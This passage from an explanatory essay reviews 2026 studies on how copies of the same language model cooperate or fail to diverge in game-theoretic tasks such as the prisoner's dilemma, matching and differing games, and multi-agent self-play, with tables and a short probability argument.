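One sentence in the paper describes the selfish pairs in the first study as contributing less, but these figures show the opposite. Their higher contributions fit the idea that a selfish agent should cooperate with its copy. That idea doesn't explain the lower contributions of the collective pairs, because copies that value collective welfare should have no reason to hold back. The effects shrank or changed sign in the second study, so the wording of the prompt probably mattered as much as any reasoning about identity. For instance, Claude Sonnet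 4 sometimes treated the repeated reminders in the first study as a sign that it should compete.

Planning may produce more consistent results than choosing directly. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues reported in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (August 2026) that agents built on foundation models consistently reached stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally. They explain this by similarity inference, in which an agent treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that a similar partner will cooperate. According to Kundu and colleagues, these agents infer similarity from the history of play, so they don't need a score supplied by someone else. However, different kinds of player can still produce the same history.

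### Matching is easy and differing is hard

Similarity helps copies in the prisoner's dilemma because their best shared outcome comes from both doing the same thing. Many other situations reward agents for doing different things. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of situation using open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, others earned a reward for matching another participant's answer, and others for giving a different one. The participants were people and 16 language models, with each model paired with an independent copy of itself.

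| Reward | Copies of a model that agreed | People who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| For matching | 72% | 31% |
| For differing | 27% | 4% |

With success worth 1 point, copies of the same model averaged 0.72 when they had to match and 0.73 when they had to differ, while people averaged 0.31 and 0.96. Copies also matched more often than people when neither matching nor differing was rewarded. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern as copies, but less strongly.

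A short calculation explains why copies struggle to differ. If two copies see the same prompt, they choose from the same probability distribution. With independent random draws, the chance that they agree is

Σ p_i²,

where p_i is the probability of answer i. A deterministic model always agrees with its copy. With n possible answers, the lowest possible chance of agreement is 1/n, when all answers are equally likely. For the 26 letters this is about 4%. An agreement rate of 27% is what two agents would produce by choosing evenly among fewer than four answers.

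Two agents with different distributions p and r agree with probability Σ p_i r_i, which can be zero even if both are deterministic. Identical agents need randomness to give different answers, and their random draws must be independent, since two copies that use the same random seed will give the same answer.

A deterministic agent can't answer differently from its copy by predicting what the copy will say. If it expects "Paris" and says "London" instead, the copy does the same, and more reasoning only changes which answer they share. In the same way, the two fictitious players who wanted to choose differently kept making the same choice.

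Ballestero and colleagues found that the models often understood the task. In the differing condition, the models wrote in their reasoning that they should pick something obscure, but copies often picked the same obscure thing. Agreement fell when the models first wrote a long list of valid answers and then chose one at random. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also helped copies to differ but made them worse at matching. Giving the models different personas reduced agreement in every condition. Even at the most extreme temperatures, the models were still better than people at matching and worse at differing.

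The experimenters also told some models that their partner was an identical copy and others that it was another person. This changed how the models reasoned about the partner but had little effect on how often they agreed. Two copies tend to agree whether or not they are told they are copies, because being told doesn't give them a way to differ.

### Self-play without communication

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to more games. They told each of thirteen models that the other players were running the same model, and had it play single rounds without communication. The two-player games had between two and ten actions. A score of 0 means the players did as well as in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, 1 means they reached the best joint outcome, and −1 the worst.

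Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best outcome in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna reached it or came close in four, but scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, the public-goods game and the battle of the sexes. The eleven open-weight models varied widely. Most scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma, and several that did well when the players had to choose the same action scored below −0.5 when they had to choose different ones. Larger models weren't consistently better.

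In games with six actions, Gemini's average score was 1.00, and that average includes the game that rewards different choices. Two copies with identical prompts and independent random draws couldn't reliably achieve a perfect score in that game, so something must have distinguished them. Perhaps each prompt showed the payoff table from that player's side. If so, Gemini used this small difference to assign the roles, while the weaker models did not.

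The open-weight models also played in two teams of two or three agents each. With two actions, most did worse than the equilibrium baseline in several games, and with three actions, nearly all did worse in nearly every game. An agent playing with one copy has to predict only one choice, whereas a team's members can split between the actions in many ways. Kundu and colleagues also found that similarity scores produced much less cooperation in a three-player public-goods game.

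Sinishaw and colleagues told every model that it faced copies, so the scores don't measure how much that information contributed. The results from Ballestero and colleagues suggest it adds little when the task is to match or differ. It could matter more in the prisoner's dilemma, where models usually defect if nobody tells them the other player is similar.

### When a shared model helps

Knowing which model an opponent runs on can improve predictions even when the players' choices are not linked. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured how often 25 models cooperated in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and found rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Always forecasting a 50% chance of cooperation gives a log loss of about 0.69 nats per round. A forecaster that knows the model's cooperation rate reduces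 the average loss to about 0.08 for GPT-5 Nano, but only to about 0.60 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Before expecting an opponent to behave like itself, an agent needs to know that both run on the same version, because models from the same company can behave very differently. The developer was the best predictor of a model's cooperation in Affonso's data, but the cooperation rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. The agent also needs records of how its model behaves, since the self-prediction studies found that models describe their own behaviour poorly.

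Instructions can matter more than the model. Two agents on the same model may serve a buyer and a seller, with different goals and private information, so that even a deterministic model gives them different moves. Agents with identical prompts can also choose differently if the model randomises. If both agents know that the model cooperates half the time, by an independent coin toss for each agent, neither agent's move is evidence about the other's. The evidential argument for cooperation therefore requires, besides a shared model, that the agents face the same decision and that their choices depend on something they share and don't yet know.

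Where these conditions hold, whether similarity helps depends on the payoffs. It helps copies that need to meet, share a convention or avoid mutual defection, and it hurts copies that need to divide up tasks, avoid congestion or check each other's work. Ballestero and colleagues give an example from hiring. Half the applicants are highly productive, and each of two firms has room for a quarter of them. Each firm uses an AI agent that can study either CVs or reference letters, which are equally informative. If the agents study different documents, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both study the same documents, they make the same mistakes, and the share falls to 69%.

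Even if each agent predicted the other's choice of document perfectly, the firms would still lose those four percentage points. A designer can prevent the loss by giving the agents different instructions, so that one reads the CVs and the other the letters. In a repeated game, the copies can create the difference themselves. If each tosses a coin until their choices differ and then repeats its own last choice, they will choose the same document in only one round on average.
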